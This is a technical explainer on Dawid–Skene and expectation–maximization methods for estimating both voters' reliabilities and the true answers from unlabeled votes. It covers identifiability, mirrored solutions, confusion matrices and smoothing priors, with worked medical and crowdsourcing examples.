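# Estimating Voter Reliability and True Answers Together with Dawid–Skene Methods

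## The problem of weighing voters without an answer key

Dawid–Skene methods are statistical procedures that take many voters' answers to many questions and jointly estimate which answers are correct and how reliable each voter is, without an answer key. They are named after Dawid and Skene, whose 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, was about errors in patient records. A voter is anyone or anything that gives answers, such as a committee member, a doctor, a paid annotator, a classifier or a language model. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) treats two language models as the voters and reconciles the labels they gave to the same material. A question is one item with a single correct answer that nobody observes.

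### The vote table

The data form a table with one row for each voter and one column for each question. Each cell holds the voter's answer, or is empty if the voter skipped the question. The table has no row for the true answers.

A small simulated case in Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, in *Beyond Condorcet*, a working paper of 2010, makes the difficulty concrete. Five voters answer ten questions with 0 or 1. Each voter has a reliability, meaning a probability of answering correctly, which stays the same for every question. The simulation set these at 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92, and made 1 the correct answer throughout. An analyst would see only the votes:

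| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

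The last row shows the majority vote, which counts every voter equally and picks the answer most voters gave. It gets six of the ten questions right, while Voter 5 alone gets all ten.

### Majority vote and the jury theorem

The standard argument for majority vote is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list its conditions: the voters choose independently, all have the same reliability p, and decide by simple majority; exactly one of two answers is correct, and both are equally likely beforehand. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0, and if p is exactly one half, it stays at one half.

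The majority of three voters is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If each voter is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p), which is 0.648 when p = 0.6. With seven such voters the probability rises to 0.710, and with thirteen voters and p = 0.8 it is 0.993.

Voters need not be equally reliable. Grofman and colleagues also report a version for unequal voters, in which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows if average reliability is above one half. It can fail in small groups. Suppose one voter is always right and two others are each right 28% of the time. Their average reliability is 0.52, but the majority is right with probability only 0.48, because the voter who is always right needs at least one of the others to agree.

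Independence is the harder condition. Dawid–Skene methods assume a weaker form called conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one voter's error carries no information about another's. Among scans that do show a tumour, for example, learning that one radiologist missed it must not change the chance that a second radiologist missed it too. Two good radiologists will still agree on most scans, so one's verdict helps predict the other's, but the true answer must account for all of that agreement.

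Secret ballots do not guarantee conditional independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, voters who never influence one another may still share evidence, training or a noisy room, and these common causes tend to push their errors in the same direction. For example, a blurred scan could lead several voters to the same wrong answer. Conditional independence is therefore an assumption about the questions as well as the voters' behavior, and every step of the derivation below depends on it.

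### The best weights when reliabilities are known

Even where the jury theorem holds, majority vote can waste information. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent voters with reliabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One expert deciding alone is right with probability 0.900, while a majority of all five is right with probability 0.877. If the two experts decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't, the probability rises to 0.927, so the weaker voters improve accuracy when they get less weight than the experts.

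How much weight should each voter get? Take a question with two answers, A and B, equally likely before anyone votes, and suppose that voter i has a known reliability pᵢ. If A is correct, a vote for A has probability pᵢ. If B is correct, the same vote is an error and has probability 1−pᵢ. Conditional independence lets us multiply these probabilities across voters. Bayes' rule gives the odds on A after the vote as the odds before it times the ratio of the two products. The odds before the vote are 1, which leaves:

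odds on A = (product of pᵢ/(1−pᵢ) over voters for A) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1−pᵢ) over voters for B)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log odds on A = (sum of log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) over voters for A) − (sum of log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) over voters for B)

Each voter adds a fixed weight, the log-odds log(p/(1−p)) of their being right, to the sum for the answer they chose. A is the more probable answer exactly when its sum is larger. No other way of using the votes can be right more often, because this rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. A voter who skips a question adds nothing to either sum, so missing votes don't affect the rule as long as skipping a question is not a clue to its answer.

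Suppose one voter of reliability 0.9 says A and three voters of reliability 0.6 say B. Using natural logarithms, the single voter has a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, while the other three have weights of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. A should therefore win, with about a 73% probability of being correct. At least six voters of reliability 0.6 would have to agree to outweigh one of reliability 0.9.

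A voter with a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of zero because their votes are no more informative than coin flips. Below 0.5, the weight is negative. Voter 4 in the table, with a reliability of 0.20, should have a weight of −1.39, so a 0 from this voter counts as evidence for 1. A voter who is wrong four times in five is as useful as one who is right four times in five, provided the analyst knows which is which.

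Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman proved this result independently for group decisions. Shapley and Grofman then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the same mathematics. They stress a property that they found counterintuitive: a voter's weight depends only on that voter's own reliability, whoever else is in the group. If one answer is more likely than the other beforehand, the individual weights stay as they are and the threshold for winning moves. (Readers who check their paper will find 0.954 as the weight for a reliability of 0.9. That is a base-10 logarithm, although the text calls it natural. The choice of base rescales every weight equally and changes no decision.)

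The weights often don't have to be very accurate. In the five-voter example, Shapley and Grofman show that weights of 0.26 for each expert and 0.16 for each of the others produce the same winner as the exact log-odds weights, however the votes split. An error in a weight does harm only when it changes which side wins, so it is reasonable to use estimated reliabilities.

### The circularity

The formula requires each voter's reliability, which we don't know. We could measure it by counting how often the voter was right, but that requires the true answers. Our best guess at the true answers is the weighted vote, whose weights depend on the reliabilities.

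An obvious shortcut is to treat the majority's answers as correct and score each voter by how often they agree with them. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem titled "Correcting a True-False Exam Without an Answer Key", which shows that agreement with the majority approximates a voter's true score. Baharad and colleagues credit the same idea to Grofman and Feld, but object that it can be inconsistent, because weights based on these scores may produce answers that differ from the majority's, and those answers would have given the voters different scores.

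The shortcut can also misjudge voters badly. In the table above, Voter 5 made no mistakes but agrees with the majority on only six questions, because the majority was wrong on the rest. Voter 1 has a true reliability of 0.46 but agrees with the majority on seven, so the shortcut rates Voter 1 above Voter 5.

### Alternating the two estimates

Dawid–Skene methods use the shortcut as a first guess, then alternate between two updates. The answer update uses the current reliabilities to compute the probability of each possible answer to each question. The reliability update then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each voter's reliability as the expected share of their votes that are correct. The two updates repeat until the probabilities and reliabilities stop changing.

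The probabilities matter a great deal here. With the agreement scores as weights, the answers in the example come out exactly as they did under majority vote, with the same four mistakes. If the procedure treated those answers as settled, it would get stuck there. But it gives Questions 2, 4 and 9 a 39% chance of being 1, and Question 8 an 18% chance. Voter 5 therefore earns partial credit for dissenting on all four, and Voter 1 loses some credit for siding with a shaky majority. A single reliability update is enough to reverse their order:

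| | True reliability | Agreement with majority | After one update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Voter 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Voter 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Voter 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Voter 5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

With the updated reliabilities, the next answer update corrects Questions 2, 4 and 9. Question 8 takes longer because Voters 2 and 3, who have the highest estimated reliabilities at that point, both got it wrong. By the time the estimates stop changing, all ten answers are right. Baharad and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how often the method gets every answer right.

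Repeating the rounds is useful because each one raises, or at least never lowers, the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed votes under a given set of reliabilities. For one question, we calculate how probable that column of votes would be if the true answer were 0 and if it were 1, and average the two. Multiplying these averages over all the questions gives the likelihood of the whole table. The calculation needs only the votes and proposed reliabilities, so we can compare one set of reliabilities with another without an answer key. In the example, the final reliabilities make the observed votes more than a hundred times as probable as the agreement scores do.

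The estimated reliabilities also make the votes nearly twice as probable as the true reliabilities do, which is normal for an estimate from ten questions. Voter 3, for example, has a true reliability of 0.92 but happened to get only eight right, and the estimate reflects that result. A high likelihood means that the estimates fit the votes well, but they can still be inaccurate.

The alternation is a special case of expectation–maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977. EM is a method for finding parameters with a high likelihood when part of the data is missing. It fills in the missing part with probabilities based on the current parameters (the expectation step), chooses the parameters that best fit the filled-in data (the maximization step), and repeats. In a vote table, the true answers are the missing data and the voters' reliabilities are the parameters. The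 likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but EM can stop at a local maximum instead of the highest likelihood.

### Two origins

Dawid and Skene came to the problem from medicine. Many of the entries in a patient record are subject to error, doctors can disagree about the same patient's history, and the patient's "true" response may not be available. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate each observer's error rates without it. Their model allows more than two possible answers and describes each voter by a full table of error rates instead of a single reliability. They called EM a "slow but sure" way to fit it. The model carries over easily to other settings. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, applies it to diagnostic tests, with tests in place of doctors. In crowdsourcing, where companies pay many strangers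 to label the same items, Gao and Zhou (2013) already called it a classical method in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*.

Baharad and colleagues reached the same procedure through Condorcet's work. Their group included the Nitzan of the 1982 theorem on optimal weights, which had left open how to find the voters' reliabilities. The group estimated them from a record of past votes. They called the point at which answers and reliabilities stop changing a "skill-evaluation equilibrium", and they recognised their procedure as a case of EM. Their working paper cites Dempster, Laird and Rubin but not Dawid and Skene, which suggests that they discovered it separately. The journal version, *Beyond Condorcet*, appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2012. Their model is simpler than Dawid and Skene's, with two equally likely answers and one reliability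 per voter. Voting theorists have since extended the approach to ballots on which several options can be correct at once. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) alternates the same two estimates for such ballots, for example when voters identify the teams visible in a football photograph.

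## Checking that the votes can reveal reliability

The alternating updates always end with some set of reliabilities, even when the votes can't determine which set is right. Suppose the same voters answered so many questions that we knew the exact long-run frequency of every pattern of votes. The model is identifiable if only one set of reliabilities could produce those frequencies. If two different sets could produce them, no method can distinguish the two, however much data we have. Inference can't succeed without identifiability, though Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, point out that identifiability is not strictly a problem of statistical inference, since it supposes that we know the frequencies exactly.

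### Two voters are too few

The simplest case is the one-coin model with two equally likely answers, where each voter has a single reliability. Two voters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂). Their votes contain no other information about reliability, and this rate alone can't determine both p₁ and p₂. For example, an agreement rate of 0.74 fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, 1 and 0.74, or about 0.85 for both. The updates would stop at one such pair, depending on the starting guess, and the output would not show that other pairs fit equally well.

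Extra voters don't help if they are guessing. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show that if all but two voters guess at random, the distribution of votes depends only on how often those two agree. The model therefore needs at least three informative voters, meaning voters whose reliability is not exactly one half.

A richer model gives each voter a separate error rate for each true answer and leaves open how common each answer is. With two answers, that makes two unknowns per voter plus one for the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. The number of vote patterns doubles with each voter, and one frequency is never free because they all add up to 1:

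| Voters | Vote patterns | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

At least three voters are needed to give enough frequencies. Epidemiologists use the same count to plan studies of diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, used three tests because it had a single population of patients. With only two tests, a second population can provide the missing frequencies. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) count six free frequencies for two tests in two populations, and six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences). This works only if each test is equally accurate in both populations and the disease is more common in one than the other. If the prevalences are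 similar, the method can perform very poorly.

Counting unknowns and free frequencies can rule out a design but can't show that it works. Allman and colleagues cite an example from Goodman in which four voters each give one of two answers to questions that fall into three true classes. Although there are 15 free frequencies for 14 unknowns, infinitely many sets of parameters fit equally well, because the equations are partly redundant. A voter's confusion matrix gives the probability of each answer for each possible true answer. When the voters' possible answers are the same as the true classes, a theorem by Kruskal implies that three voters are enough to determine the parameters for almost all confusion matrices, up to the naming of the classes. The exceptions include any trio in which one voter's answers are unrelated to the truth.

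### The three-voter formula

With three voters and the one-coin model, we can solve for the reliabilities by hand. Subtract one half from the agreement rate of voters 1 and 2, which we write a₁₂, and the result factorises:

a₁₂ − ½ = 2p₁p₂ − p₁ − p₂ + ½ = 2(p₁−½)(p₂−½)

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiply the two equations that involve voter 1 and divide by the one that doesn't. Voters 2 and 3 cancel, which leaves:

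(p₁−½)² = (a₁₂−½)(a₁₃−½) ÷ [2(a₂₃−½)]

Suppose the true reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Voters 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of questions, voters 1 and 3 on 58%, and voters 2 and 3 on 56%. An analyst who knows only these three rates can work backwards:

- Voter 1: 0.24 × 0.08 ÷ (2 × 0.06) = 0.16, whose square root is 0.4, so p₁ = 0.9.
- Voter 2: 0.24 × 0.06 ÷ (2 × 0.08) = 0.09, whose square root is 0.3, so p₂ = 0.8.
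- Voter 3: 0.08 × 0.06 ÷ (2 × 0.24) = 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so p₃ = 0.6.

The calculation doesn't use an answer key. The formula also holds when one answer is more common than the other, because in the one-coin model how often two voters agree doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

Estimating a separate error rate for each true answer requires a three-way statistic as well as the covariances. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the solution for three voters who each vote 0 or 1. Let θ be the share of questions whose true answer is 1, and let Jᵢ be voter i's probability of voting 1 when 1 is correct minus the probability of voting 1 when 0 is correct. The covariance between two voters is θ(1−θ)JᵢJⱼ, which is again a product, so the same cancellation works. To separate θ from the Js, we take each voter's deviation from their own average vote, multiply the three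 deviations on each question, and average over questions. The result is θ(1−θ)(1−2θ)J₁J₂J₃. With the three covariances and the three average votes, this gives seven equations for seven unknowns, which are θ and two error rates per voter.

An identifiable reliability can still be hard to estimate. In the example, the agreement rate between voters 2 and 3 is only 0.06 above one half, and the formula for voter 1 divides by that difference. With 100 shared questions, an observed agreement rate commonly differs from the true rate by 0.05 by chance. If the observed rate is 0.61 instead of 0.56, voter 1's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If it is 0.51, the estimate is 1.48, which is impossible for a probability. When there are more than three voters, Bonald and Combes reduce this problem by using, for each voter, the pair of other voters whose votes are most strongly correlated. Their estimates can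 serve as final reliabilities or as a starting point for the alternating updates.

### The mirrored solution

The formula gives the square of p−½, so it leaves a sign open. All three agreement rates in the example are above one half, so the voters must all be on the same side of it. Their reliabilities are either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. More votes wouldn't settle which, and the proof takes two lines:

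Replacing every p by 1−p swaps the probability of any pattern of votes when 1 is correct with its probability when 0 is correct. The likelihood averages these two probabilities, so it stays the same.

Every solution therefore has a mirrored solution, which flips all the answers and makes two-answer votes exactly as probable. For the five-voter table in the previous section, the mirror of the final estimates is 0.55, 0.35, 0.17, 0.82 and 0.09, with 0 instead of 1 as the answer to all ten questions.

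Excluding the mirror solution requires an assumption from outside the votes. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common ones, which are that reliability is at least one half for every voter, on average, or for one particular voter. Baharad and colleagues assume instead that a unanimous vote is more likely right than wrong. This means that the product of all the voters' reliabilities p is greater than the product of their error probabilities 1−p, or equivalently that their log-odds weights add up to more than zero.

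The assumption about every voter is the most demanding, and votes can contradict it. If two voters agree on clearly fewer than half of their shared questions, one of them must have a reliability below one half. The assumption would have been false for Voter 4 in the table, whose true reliability was 0.20. Apart from ties, exactly one solution in every mirrored pair satisfies the assumption about the average, and the same is true of the assumption about unanimity. The votes therefore cannot show that either assumption selected the wrong solution.

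The two assumptions usually pick the same solution, but not always. Suppose one voter has a reliability of 0.99 and four others have 0.35. A unanimous vote is right 89% of the time, yet the average reliability is 0.48, so an analyst who assumes an average above one half would choose the mirror solution. With one voter at 0.01 and four at 0.65, the unanimity assumption fails instead. Baharad and colleagues call their unanimity assumption far weaker than what the jury theorem requires, but it doesn't follow from the assumption about the average. It also gives great influence to voters with estimates near 0 or 1, whose log-odds are enormous and hard to estimate. The assumption about the average is probably safer unless there is good reason to expect one outstanding voter in a poor group.

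Baharad and colleagues drew reliabilities evenly between 0 and 1, subject only to their unanimity assumption. The average was therefore often barely above one half, which made the choice between a solution and its mirror close. With 100 questions and many voters, their procedure got 94% of answers right. Most of the errors came from trials in which small errors in the estimates led the procedure to choose the mirror, making every answer wrong. Failure to find a high likelihood was not the main cause, since the estimated reliabilities had a higher likelihood than the true ones in 99.1% of 10,000 trials with 500 voters. An average accuracy of 94% can therefore hide a small risk of total failure. When they instead drew reliabilities between 0.1 and 1, which raised the average to about 0.55, accuracy with 500 voters came close to 100% as the number of questions grew.

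Bonald and Combes prove that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Their hard case has two good voters, two equally bad ones, and a crowd barely better than chance. If the good and bad pairs swap places, the average reliability stays the same, and the swap is detectable only through their faint agreement with the crowd. To get the signs right, any method needs a number of questions that grows with the inverse square of the group's total margin over chance, so halving the margin quadruples that number. The analyst can detect a complete flip much more easily with a few gold questions, whose correct answers are known from outside the vote.

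### Three or more answers

With more than two possible answers, the one-coin model spreads a voter's errors evenly over the wrong ones, which rules out the mirror-image solution that exists with two answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that three voters who answer the same questions are enough to identify every reliability, provided that none of the three is exactly at chance, which is 1/K for K answers. This holds even if all three are worse than chance.

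The proof rescales each reliability to s = (Kp−1)/(K−1), which is zero at chance and 1 for a perfect voter. A pair's agreement rate exceeds 1/K by (K−1)/K × sᵢsⱼ. This is another product of two terms, so changing the sign of every s leaves it unchanged. The votes of three voters together contain something new. For each possible answer, score a voter 1 if they chose it and 0 if not, subtract 1/K, multiply the three voters' scores, and add up the products over all the answers. The long-run average is:

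(K−1)(K−2)/K² × s₁s₂s₃

Unlike a product of two terms, a product of three changes sign when every s does. Dividing it by the product for voters 1 and 2 isolates s₃, including its sign. With two answers, the factor K−2 is zero, so the whole expression is zero and the sign can't be recovered from it.

If three voters each have a reliability of 0.6 and choose among three answers, any two of them agree on 44% of questions. Any two also agree on 44% if each voter's reliability is 0.067, far below chance, because they usually avoid the correct answer and choose between the two wrong ones. But all three voters agree on 23.2% of questions in the first case and only 20.4% in the second.

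That is a small difference to rely on entirely, and it depends on errors being evenly spread and independent. When Rozza and colleagues fitted the model to single answers from nine language models, every split of their data had a solution with a higher likelihood than the one they reported. That solution got only about 9% of answers right, against more than 70% for theirs. With this much data, the true reliabilities should have had the highest likelihood if the assumptions held. A likely reason they didn't is that pairs of language models gave the same wrong answer at least ten percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

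Full confusion matrices bring back the ambiguity, because renaming the true classes and rearranging every voter's matrix to match leaves the predicted votes unchanged. There are K! ways to do this, so four answers allow 24 equally good solutions. We can use the votes to group the questions and estimate how each voter responds to each group, but not to tell which group should be named "A". In the one-coin model with three or more answers, the names stay fixed because any renaming would break the model's pattern, in which the correct answer has its own probability and the wrong answers are equally likely. With two answers, there is only one wrong answer, so swapping the names preserves the pattern.

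In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) add an assumption to identify which answer each class corresponds to. They divide the voters into three groups and assume that, on average within each group, voters are more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If a group most often answers "B" for a class of questions, that class is B. Individual voters can favor a wrong answer as long as their group's average still favors the correct one.

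### Overlap, stability and independence

So far every voter has answered every question. In crowdsourcing, most voters answer only a small share of the questions, and their reliabilities can be compared only through shared questions. In *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019) express this as a condition on a graph with a point for each voter and a line between any two who share questions. In the two-answer one-coin model, enough votes determine the reliabilities, apart from the mirror, if and only if every connected part of the graph contains a loop with an odd number of voters, none of whom are guessing. Voters who guess are excluded because their votes carry no information from one neighbour to the next.

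If one day-shift doctor and one night-shift doctor read each scan in a hospital, every line joins doctors from different shifts, so every loop has an even number of lines. Suppose the day doctors have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the night doctors 0.7 and 0.6. If we halve the day doctors' distances from one half and double the night doctors', the reliabilities become 0.7 and 0.65 for the day and 0.9 and 0.7 for the night. Every agreement rate stays the same, but the night shift is now the more reliable one. We could not have found this problem by comparing the number of agreement rates with the number of unknowns, because there are four of each.

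Three voters who answer the same question form a triangle, the shortest odd loop. The simplest safeguard is therefore to have at least three voters answer some of the questions, and to link everyone else to them through chains of shared questions. If the voters split into groups that share no questions, each group needs its own triangle. Each group also needs its own assumption to rule out the mirror, because one group can flip without the others.

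Recovering voters' confusion matrices generally requires questions that three voters have all answered. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that questions shared by only two voters can be enough if each class has a specialist, meaning a voter who recognises that class well and almost never applies its label to items from other classes. We don't need to know who the specialists are. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning questions so that every pair of voters shares some, which guarantees that each voter overlaps with the specialists.

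Reliability must also be stable across questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and three voters are each right on 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each voter is right on 55%. Each voter's average reliability is 0.75. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall, from which the three-voter formula gives a reliability of 0.82. More data would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting the error.

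Mixed difficulty does this damage by breaking conditional independence, since one voter's error suggests that the question was hard and that the others are more likely to be wrong too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives a medical example, in which every test misses mild cases more often than severe ones. Tests that measure the same thing can also fail together. The Nairobi study defended independence by saying that its tests had different targets, but two of the three detect antibodies. Three voters' votes can't settle these doubts, because estimating the model's seven unknowns uses all seven frequencies. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* likewise concludes that limiting how dependent its three judges could be takes evidence from outside their votes, such as human checks. A fourth voter leaves six frequencies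 unused, which makes some tests of the model possible.

### A checklist before fitting

1. Draw the graph of shared questions. Each connected group should include questions that at least three voters answered.
2. Within each group, find three voters whose pairwise agreement rates are all clearly different from chance (one half for two answers, 1/K for K).
3. For confusion matrices, compare the unknowns with the free frequencies. If there are too few frequencies, add a voter, add a population with a different mix of answers, or use a simpler model.
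4. Write down the assumption that excludes the mirror or names the classes. After fitting, check how narrowly the chosen solution meets it, and get some gold questions if the margin is small.
5. Separate easy from hard material where possible, and list any voters who share training, evidence or methods.

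## Choosing a model of voter error

If we can estimate reliability from the votes, we next have to decide how detailed a model of each voter's errors to use. A detailed model can capture habits that a single reliability number can't, such as a doctor's tendency to grade patients too high. But it also has more unknowns to estimate from the same votes.

### Three levels of detail

Let π(k, l) be the entry in a voter's confusion matrix for answer l when the correct answer is k. With K possible answers, the matrix has K rows and K columns, and each row adds up to 1. The standard models differ in how tightly they restrict the matrix:

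| Model | Probability of the correct answer k | Probability of each wrong answer l | Numbers per voter | Total for 50 voters and 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin | p | (1−p)/(K−1) | 1 | 50 |
| One reliability per true answer | pₖ | (1−pₖ)/(K−1) | K | 250 |
| Full confusion matrix | π(k, k) | π(k, l) | K(K−1) | 1,000 |

Each voter's full matrix has K(K−1) free entries because the last entry in each row follows from the others. Each model may also estimate how common each correct answer is, which adds four numbers for five answers, regardless of the number of voters. If the 50 voters answered 20 questions each, they would cast 1,000 votes, only one for each free entry in their full matrices.

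The answer update has the same form in all three models. If lᵢ is the answer that voter i gave, then:

score of k = log(share of questions with answer k) + (sum of log πᵢ(k, lᵢ) over voters)

Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability of each answer. When there are two equally common answers and each voter has a single reliability, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds sum derived earlier.

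With two answers, there is only one possible error for each true answer, so the second and third models in the table are the same. A single reliability can still hide large differences in a voter's accuracy between the two true answers. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the two-answer matrix to the votes of five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of thousands of teeth. They estimated that Dentist 1 was right on 99% of healthy teeth but only 41% of decayed ones, while Dentist 5 was right on 69% of healthy teeth and 91% of decayed ones.

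If 80% of the teeth were healthy, overall reliability would be 87% for Dentist 1 and 73% for Dentist 5, so the one-coin model would give Dentist 1 more weight on every tooth. But Dentist 1 calls 59% of decayed teeth healthy, compared with 9% for Dentist 5, so a verdict of "healthy" from Dentist 1 is weak evidence.

### The anaesthetists' grades

Dawid and Skene illustrated the full matrix with the grades that five anaesthetists gave to 45 patients before surgery. The anaesthetists graded each patient's health from 1 to 4, using a standard form. Anaesthetist 1 graded each form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded each form once, for a total of 315 votes.

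Pullin and colleagues refitted these votes with a mild prior, explained below. They estimate that about 37% of patients belong in grade 1, 41% in grade 2, 14% in grade 3 and 7% in grade 4. Their confusion matrix for Anaesthetist 2 is:

| True grade | Votes 1 | Votes 2 | Votes 3 | Votes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
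| 4 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Anaesthetist 2 tends to grade too high. Of the 21 patients whose most probable grade is 2, Anaesthetist 2 gave a 3 to eight and a 1 to only one. Anaesthetist 5 is slightly more reliable when the true grade is 2, voting correctly with probability 0.65, and errs about equally in both directions, voting 1 with probability 0.15 and 3 with probability 0.16.

A vote of 3 from Anaesthetist 2 is therefore weak evidence for grade 3 over grade 2. It is only twice as probable when the true grade is 3 as when it is 2, although it is about 15 times as probable when the true grade is 3 as when it is 1. The same vote from Anaesthetist 1 is about 11 times as probable when the true grade is 3 as when it is 2.

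Anaesthetist 2 has an average reliability of 0.65 across patients. In a one-coin model with that reliability, a vote of 3 would favor grade 3 over each of the other grades by about 5.6 to 1. This overstates the evidence against grade 2 and understates the evidence against grade 1. A model with a separate reliability for each true grade has the same problem because it also spreads errors evenly. When Pullin and colleagues fitted that model, Anaesthetist 2 had a 0.14 probability of giving a grade 2 patient each of the wrong grades, 1, 3 and 4.

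Treating one person's repeated votes as independent can change which answer is most probable, as it does for patient 12. Anaesthetist 1 gave this patient a 2 on all three occasions, while the other four voted 3, 3, 4 and 3. The fitted model gives grade 2 a probability of 87%. If we keep the matrices fixed and count Anaesthetist 1 only once, grade 3 becomes the most probable, at roughly 64%.

### Voters with few answers

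A full matrix needs enough votes in every row, but the rows for rare answers can be almost empty. In the refit, Patient 11 is the only patient whose most probable grade is 4, and every anaesthetist except Anaesthetist 1 voted on this patient just once.

The basic reliability update uses observed shares, so a voter who got the only grade 4 patient right receives a reliability of 1 on grade 4 and a probability of 0 for every error on that grade. If a voter's π(k, l) is zero, a single vote of l from that voter rules out k, however everyone else votes. Pullin and colleagues point out that fits without a prior often produce such zeros, including in the 1979 paper.

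These vetoes can change the answers. Without a prior, the updates can converge to a solution in which Anaesthetist 2 never makes a mistake on grades 3 and 4. Patient 2 received five votes for grade 3 and two for grade 4, but one of the votes for grade 4 came from Anaesthetist 2. This rules out grade 3, so the patient is assigned to grade 4, which keeps Anaesthetist 2's estimated error rate on those grades at zero. The refit with a prior gives grade 3 a probability of 98%. The two solutions disagree about four of the 45 patients.

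The usual remedy is to add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary earlier votes. The smoothed reliability update is:

new π(k, l) = (n(k, l) + b(k, l)) ÷ (n(k) + N)

Here n(k) is the sum of the current probabilities of answer k over all the questions this voter answered, and n(k, l) is the same sum over only the questions on which the voter answered l. The pseudo-count for each cell is b(k, l), and N is their total across a row. Pullin and colleagues use N = 8 by default, with 60% of the imaginary votes correct and the rest spread evenly over the wrong answers. They chose these values because they worked reasonably well in a range of simulations.

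Take Anaesthetist 1, who gave Patient 11 a 4 three times, and ignore the small chance that other patients also belong in grade 4. Eight imaginary votes at 60% make 4.8 correct votes, and the other 3.2 give each wrong grade 1.07:

- Correct grade: (3 + 4.8) ÷ (3 + 8) = 0.71, instead of 1.
- Each wrong grade: (0 + 1.07) ÷ (3 + 8) = 0.10, instead of 0.

The refit, which does allow for other grade 4 patients, gives 0.69 for the correct grade. For someone who voted once and was right, the formula gives 5.8 ÷ 9 = 0.64, close to the 0.63 to 0.65 in the other anaesthetists' matrices. These figures come mostly from the prior, so they don't show that the anaesthetists are bad at recognising grade 4. With 30 correct votes out of 30, the estimate would rise to 0.92.

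The same formula works for the one-coin model, with a single row that pools all of a voter's answers. On two-answer questions, a voter with three correct votes out of three would get an infinite log-odds weight without smoothing, but a weight of 0.89 with the prior above.

With smoothing, the updates maximize the likelihood multiplied by the prior, so a round never lowers that product, though it may lower the likelihood itself. Because most of the imaginary votes are correct, the prior also favors solutions in which voters beat chance, rather than the mirrored or renamed versions of those solutions.

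The strength of the prior is a matter of judgment. The Stan manual suggests 2.5K correct pseudo-votes and one for each wrong answer. With four grades, three correct votes out of three would then give an estimate of 0.81 instead of 0.71. It is sensible to run the analysis with both priors and see which answers change.

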